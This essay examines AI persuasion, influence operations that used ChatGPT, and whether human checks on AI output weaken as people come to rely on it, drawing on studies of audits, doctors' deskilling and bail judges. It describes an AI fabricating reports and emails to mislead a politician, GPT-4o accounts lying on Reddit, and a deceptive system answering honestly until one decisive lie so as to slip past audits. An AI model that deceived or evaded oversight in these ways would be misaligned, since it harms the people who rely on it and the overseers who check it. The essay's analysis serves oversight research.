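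The Russian operators ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and audio scripts, and that some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. In one case, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in the name of a Peruvian education authority, telling them to hold events that referred to a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. But OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

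The score of 5 does not measure ChatGPT's persuasiveness, because the local employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published material themselves. AI made parts of the work easier, but OpenAI writes that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

The Iranian campaign is a more useful comparison because the same people used ChatGPT in two ways. They used it to polish articles credited to seven invented journalists and to pitch the articles to editors, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anybody liked or answered. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

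The difference between the two was distribution. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI had described this limit in 2024, when he said in a story carried by LAist that AI helps campaigns produce more text but doesn't put it in front of people in a credible way. The Iranians partly solved this problem by persuading a few editors, who are supposed to stop false text, to publish theirs to an existing audience. In the formula, e can therefore rise from almost nothing to a large number because one person approved a text.

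OpenAI's reports also leave out campaigns that used other models or that OpenAI didn't catch, and clumsy campaigns are presumably easier to catch than good ones.

### What a missing effect rules out

The sceptics have shown that AI did not visibly swing the midterms. This is stronger evidence against a large hidden effect than against a small one. Suppose polls in key races typically miss by about 4 points in either direction for reasons unrelated to AI, and that the misses follow a bell curve. If AI advertising had secretly given Republicans an extra 5 points, other factors must have taken away 9 for them to finish 4 points below their polls, as they did. That would be quite unusual. If it had given them 1 point, other factors must have taken away 5, which is barely more unusual than 4.

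| Supposed AI effect in the Republicans' favour | How many times likelier the actual miss is if AI had no effect |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 280 |
| 5 points | 7.6 |
| 1 point | 1.3 |
| 0.5 points | 1.1 |

The typical polling miss of 4 points is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that the polls picked up none of the AI effect. Different assumptions would change the numbers more than the pattern. The election is strong evidence against an enormous effect but almost no evidence against a small one, because small shifts are very hard to detect even with good data, and an election result is a single noisy observation.

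This doesn't mean that a small effect exists. Someone who predicted an effect of 10 points and now suggests one of half a point, which nobody can measure, has given up most of the original claim and should admit it.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) finds experiments on AI persuasion impressive but contrived, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of results in the world. Linch's best guess is that AI systems are somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. Persuasion here includes building relationships, attracting attention and shaping what a whole group believes, as well as winning arguments in text.

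That seems a fair judgement about persuasion in general, but Linch also gives a reason to think that experiments can understate how persuasive AI can be. When OpenAI had people rate arguments like those on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later let GPT-4o post on the real forum without telling anyone, and its accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. The two tests measured different things, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the accounts on the forum also lied, posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Ethics boards rightly prevent most experiments from testing such lies, which a deceptive system would be free to tell.

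Members of that forum had also asked strangers to argue with them, whereas the midterm voters had not. Nearly all the sceptics' evidence concerns uninvited messages to the public, and Tadepalli says he is discussing only political and social media persuasion. Their evidence therefore bears mainly on e, which is already 1 for an official who asked for the advice. If such advice made every county slightly more willing to postpone repairs, the change would not show up in polls, vote counts or retweets. To find effects inside institutions, researchers would have to examine the institutions' own decisions.

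### Whether rival systems cancel out

A shared lean requires that people share a system, and they can choose among several. If one company's model slightly favours postponing repairs and another's slightly favours doing them early, the two might cancel out. The average lean across all users is each system's lean multiplied by its share of users, added together:

B = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

B is zero if two equally popular systems lean 2 points in opposite directions, but real leans may not cancel exactly. If they are independent, the square-root rule applies again, with n as the number of systems instead of readers. If four equally popular systems each typically lean 2 points, their average lean would typically be 1 point. For three such systems with 60%, 20% and 20% of users, it would typically be about 1.3 points. Adding more readers would not reduce these averages.

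Even this assumes that the companies' errors are unrelated, and they aren't. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two different models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. The companies also want to please similar customers. In the Claude study, users gave more approval than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This tempts every company to train its model on such approval, which OpenAI thinks made GPT-4o more agreeable. Competition depends on dissatisfied customers to punish a bad product. Users who had acted on a message they later regretted were less approving, but those who appeared to have adopted and acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably.

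Opposing biases that cancel on average can still affect individuals and groups. If half of all patients use a chatbot that recommends a medicine too often and half use one that recommends it too rarely, the total amount taken may be exactly right while many patients take too much or too little. In an election, opposing biases can cancel in the vote count but may still leave the two groups of users further apart.

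Rival systems would protect a reader better if that reader consulted both and they disagreed. But *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, discussed earlier, suggests that two AI systems may be unable to catch each other's lies even if they debate each other and don't collude.

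## Whether reliance wears the checks down

Every estimate so far treats a check's strength as fixed. The law students in Los Angeles caught most of their assistant's mistakes, but each reviewed only 12 cases. Nobody knows how many mistakes they would catch in their third year of using the assistant, after thousands of cases in which it was nearly always right.

According to the objection from reliance, human and institutional checks would catch fewer errors as people come to rely on AI. People check advice because it might be wrong, so they have less reason to check a source that is usually right. If an AI writes sound reports for a county for two years, the officials who stop checking them get more done with no visible loss. The checks would then weaken because the system is good, and readers of the best systems would be the least prepared for a bad answer. Premise 5 of the friction argument,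 that the checks keep their strength as people use AI more, would be false.

### An adviser with a good record

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes this case with a story about a busy politician. The politician's AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining them. Over the next month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes graphs showing the adviser's foreign policy suggestions went badly, and constituents email about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. The AI fabricated the think tank report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The politician also remembers dismissing the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state spent $40 million on emergency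 repairs.

The false claim in this story doesn't have to be unusually eloquent to be believed, because it looks like all the true ones before it. Someone who doubted everything such an adviser said would be worse off in most weeks.

The essay assumes an AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and is trying hard to make them believe particular falsehoods, perhaps because a foreign government tampered with its training. The essay also limits its claim to "slightly crazy" beliefs, like the one about the adviser, and doesn't expect an AI to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

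The essay argues that governments have already started adopting AI, in response to the objection that they adopt technology too slowly for any of this to matter. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and legislative staff use AI assistants to summarise bills. These examples show that officials have access to AI, but not that they use it much or trust it.

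Another objection is that people are stubborn, especially about things they don't want to believe. The essay's answer is that people tend to believe what they have an incentive to believe, and they will usually have an incentive to believe a capable AI. The AI has been useful before, their colleagues treat it as an authority, and anyone who stops to doubt it will work more slowly than a rival who doesn't. This is the essay's best answer, because it applies whatever the lie is about. Cegłowski's cat had no reason to think that getting into the carrier would benefit it, but the politician has gained from nearly all the earlier advice.

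The remaining objection is that the truth will come out, because the people hurt by a lie will speak up. The essay doubts that they would reach or persuade the politician. The AI may decide which messages the politician sees and summarise a complaint unfairly. Someone who walks into the office to protest offers one argument against the many that the politician has already heard. The essay compares this to tobacco executives, who long maintained that smoking was safe. The comparison is weak, because the executives had a lot of money at stake and most of the public did eventually learn the truth. But that took decades, and a delay that long would be little help to the adviser.

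In the comments, the sceptic who had compared AI systems to technical advisers asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that would not have happened with human advisers. The essay's author had no particular guess, but suggested that many decisions could be catastrophic together even if none was catastrophic alone. The author also thought that human advisers had done limited damage because they struggled to influence many decision makers at once, and because the people they advised still did most of the thinking about whether a claim was true.

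The sceptic accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to much more capable systems, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. The sceptic's phrase, the "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence", describes the problem better. The debating and petition experiments reveal little about this temptation because their participants chatted only briefly with a stranger who had no record of competence to trust.

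The sceptic's question is fair, and the answer to it is rather weak if the claim is about catastrophe. But the friction argument also covers smaller harms. A county that defers to an AI on every question about roads will accept a bad inspection schedule along with a hundred good ideas.

### When a careful reader stops checking

A simple calculation shows how a good record can end checking even if nobody is lazy. Suppose a reader knows nothing about a system at first, and treats every possible error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If the reader then checks n answers and all of them are good, the estimated chance that the next one is bad is

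1 / (n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

Suppose also that an undetected error costs the reader 1,000 times as much as a check, and that a check always finds the error. Checking is then worthwhile as long as

1,000 / (n + 2) > 1.

| Good answers so far | Estimated chance that the next is bad | Expected cost of not checking it (a check costs 1) |
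|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 8 | 10% | 100 |
| 98 | 1% | 10 |
| 998 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 9,998 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

After 998 good answers, the reader has no reason to keep checking. A reader who gets ten answers per working day would reach that point in about five months.

If errors are random, the reader is right to stop checking. Suppose the system makes one error in every 5,000 answers, on no particular subject, and each error is as bad for the reader as the work of 1,000 checks. Over the next 10,000 answers, a reader who checks nothing will suffer about two errors, which is as bad as the work of 2,000 checks. Checking every answer would take 10,000 checks.

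The calculation goes wrong if somebody chooses where the errors fall. Suppose the system gives honest answers about everything except which company should build the county's bridges. It would answer 998 questions about potholes and parking exactly as an honest system would, so those answers can't help the reader tell the two apart. A reader who began with a 1% suspicion that the system was set up this way should be at least as suspicious afterwards. The rule of succession assumes that the next answer comes from the same process as the earlier ones, and a deceptive system can break that assumption at any point.

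Past good answers can be a poor guide to future ones even when the system is honest. An official who got good answers about potholes may move on to harder questions about bridges, where the system is less reliable. The developer may also replace the model, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, in which case the 998 good answers came from a system the official no longer uses.

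A reader who stops checking gets no more evidence about how reliable the answers are, so the estimate should stay at 1 in 1,000. But a reader who counts every uneventful week as another success will grow more confident without good reason.

Random audits solve part of this problem. Suppose the reader goes on checking 5% of answers, chosen by lot, however good the record looks. This costs only 50 checks per 1,000 answers. If the system gives k false answers, the chance of catching at least one is

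1 − 0.95ᵏ.

If an audit has a 5% chance of catching any one false answer, its chance of catching at least one is about half when there are 14 and 95% when there are 59. Audits will therefore probably expose repeated lying, but they will usually miss a single lie, even a decisive one.

Audits can also deter whoever is behind the lies, if exposure would harm them enough. With a 5% audit, a single lie is not worth the risk only if the loss from exposure would be more than 19 times the gain from success. A company that could lose all its government contracts might well be deterred, but a foreign government that had tampered with the system would have much less to lose.

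To guard against a single decisive lie, the reader has to decide how much to check by the size of the decision. If an error would cost 100,000 times as much as a check, then under the same rule the reader keeps checking until 99,998 answers have been good, which would take about 400 years if the county gets one report every working day. So the county could audit its routine answers at random and check every answer behind a large decision, though it would still need a check that can find the flaw.

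### Attention, skill and staff

Checks can weaken in three different ways as reliance builds up, and they differ in how hard they are to repair:

| What is lost | What happens in the county | What it takes to recover | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | The engineer could find the flaw but no longer looks for it | A scare or a new instruction | Researchers have measured low vigilance, but rarely how it changes as a good record grows |
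| Skill | The engineer looks but no longer recognises the flaw | Months or years of practice | One study of doctors found a decline and another did not |
| Staff and procedures | The county no longer employs the engineer or requires the review | Money, a vote and somebody to hire | Measured in software, mostly a forecast elsewhere |

Skitka's students followed many wrong instructions from an automated aid, but her experiment did not track whether they followed more of them over time. A software company where AI doubled each developer's output provides more relevant evidence, because human review there became less thorough. But reviewers were as careful with code labelled as AI-written as with other code, which suggests the cause was overwork rather than growing trust. In an experiment on stealth persuasion, the effect did not clearly grow over eight weeks, though the experiment measured people's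 opinions rather than their checking.

People can also follow a machine without trusting it. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright thinks this may be because the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judges. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to it if things go wrong, and so takes less personal risk than one who releases someone against it.

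This kind of pressure can arise even if the AI has no long record of good answers. An official who overrules an AI about bridges and turns out to be wrong will look foolish, but one who follows its bad advice can blame the software. A county could reduce the pressure by asking officials to explain why they accepted an AI's recommendation, as well as why they rejected one.

### Doctors before and after AI

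The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. Like the reader of an AI-written report, the doctor has to decide how much to check independently, although these tools produce marks rather than text.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000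 colonoscopies.

Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients, compared with 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second group. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but its size is uncertain (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

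The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found cancers in eight patients, compared with six earlier. So the extra misses may have been mainly less dangerous growths, though the study was too small to settle this.

A heavier workload could also explain the decline. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

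A Norwegian trial helps to separate lost skill from changed habits, because it tested doctors after taking the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They counted how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

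| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse without the AI afterwards than they had before using it. For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish experts, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2.

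Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a box on the screen might search less on days without one, but search properly again once the boxes are permanently removed. If so, the Polish study measured a loss of vigilance rather than skill.

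This reading is plausible, but the two studies used different AI tools and counted different kinds of growths. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and they were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Worry about lost skill is much more common than evidence of it. In a survey of American health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI is changing clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

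Even a large loss of unaided skill could be worth accepting if the AI more than made up for it. In 20 earlier trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors always had the AI, their loss of unaided skill would matter mainly when it broke down. But the friction argument depends on a narrower skill, noticing the AI's mistakes, which neither study measured. An engineer could become worse at writing bridge reports from scratch and still be good at spotting a circular argument in somebody else's. The ability to spot errors could also decline, since people often learn what a bad report leaves out by having to write one.

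### Cutting the check itself

An organisation that trusts its AI may eventually stop paying for the people who check it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) include this in *Gradual Disempowerment* as part of a much larger argument that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI trying to seize it. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human labour to function. If AI does the labour, they no longer need people for it, and people's votes and purchases influence them less.

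Two of the mechanisms Kulveit and colleagues describe apply to the checks on AI text. Companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose out to those that hand over more control to AI. And people who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to learn it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to inspect bridges may not train as a bridge engineer, and the county may not replace one who retires. The county could then run short of engineers before any AI was good enough to replace them, and would have to rely on the AI anyway.

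This is a forecast. Competition already pushes organisations to cut delay, which gives it some support, but the paper does not measure how many checks have disappeared. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a few years, or a disaster frightened people, organisations might have time to notice which checks they had lost and hire people to restore some of them.

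In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey are even more pessimistic, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the free press. They argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people.

In a draft of the article, Hartzog and Silbey describe how the first two could happen. When AI seems good enough, financial pressure leads an organisation to replace people with it. The organisation then loses what experienced employees would have taught their successors, and the points at which somebody might have objected. Their example of a valuable objector is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided not to report to his superiors an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a computer error.

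Petrov's case illustrates friction and the need for people to be present to provide it. It is much weaker evidence that organisations using AI will remove people like him. The draft cites a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into thinking when they used generative AI, but the survey recorded only how they judged their own effort at one time. It doesn't show that their employers were removing checks.

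Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, responded to Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI destroys institutions by asking "compared to…what?" He complained that they compare AI with institutions as they are supposed to work. Paul Horwitz, who recounts the response in a 2026 review for the law journal Jotwell, thinks it somewhat misses the point of an article about how institutions hold together, but he also thinks respect for institutions' rules was declining before AI arrived.

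Perlman's question is the right one for the friction argument. The Los Angeles court's review of default judgments seems to have stopped few bad ones, if any, so the public would lose very little protection if AI led the court to abolish that review. The loss would be much greater at an organisation whose engineers regularly send reports back.

The clearest measurements so far come from software. At the company where output doubled, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes than before, and StrongDM forbids human review. Neither example shows how much harm followed, and software companies can test their code automatically, which a county can't do with a bridge report. Organisations can also add checks when they stop trusting what they receive; for example, a conference could make authors explain their papers on video.

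### Judges who went back to their old habits

Some of the best evidence against the objection that reliance wears the checks down comes from American courts, where judges paid less attention to an algorithm over time. In 2011, Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. The assessment used a defendant's record to estimate the danger of releasing them before trial. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, analysed more than a million criminal cases from the state in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*.

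In the months after the law took effect, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). But the judges gradually returned to their previous habits, and by the start of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how judges used risk scores in sentencing. The scores led to longer sentences for defendants rated high risk and shorter ones for those rated low risk, but judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac add that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that the judges had aims that weren't built into the algorithm.

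These results count against any claim that people must become more dependent on a machine the longer they use it. Experienced professionals with firm views and the power to decide can become less dependent on it over the years. But this isn't necessarily because they caught the algorithm making mistakes. Stevenson attributes the change to the return of old habits, which can lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

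A judge has to decide the case with or without a risk score, so ignoring the score creates no extra work, but an official who rejects an AI's twelve-page report has to write another one. People are therefore probably more tempted to defer to systems that do the work than to those that only comment on it, although nobody has compared the two in the same courtroom.

People can also lose trust in a machine after seeing it make a mistake, and this can lead to "algorithm aversion", psychologists' term for a reluctance to use algorithms. Pedersen and colleagues mention this aversion as a possible reason the AI did not help their experienced doctors. Some doctors found the tool's alert sound disturbing, and false alarms could be exhausting.

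The rule of succession also tells a reader to react to a visible error. If b of the first n answers were bad, the estimated chance that the next is bad is

(b + 1) / (n + 2).

Suppose the reader finds the first error in the 999th answer. The estimated error rate rises to 2 in 1,001, about twice what it was, and checking becomes worthwhile again. It stays worthwhile for roughly another 1,000 answers, even if all of them are good, which can mean months of checking.

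But the reader has to see the mistake. Invented references and imaginary football matches give people a good reason to stay suspicious of everything else an AI writes. If developers get rid of these obvious errors before the subtle ones, readers will see fewer warning signs while still missing the errors in arguments like the one about the bridges.
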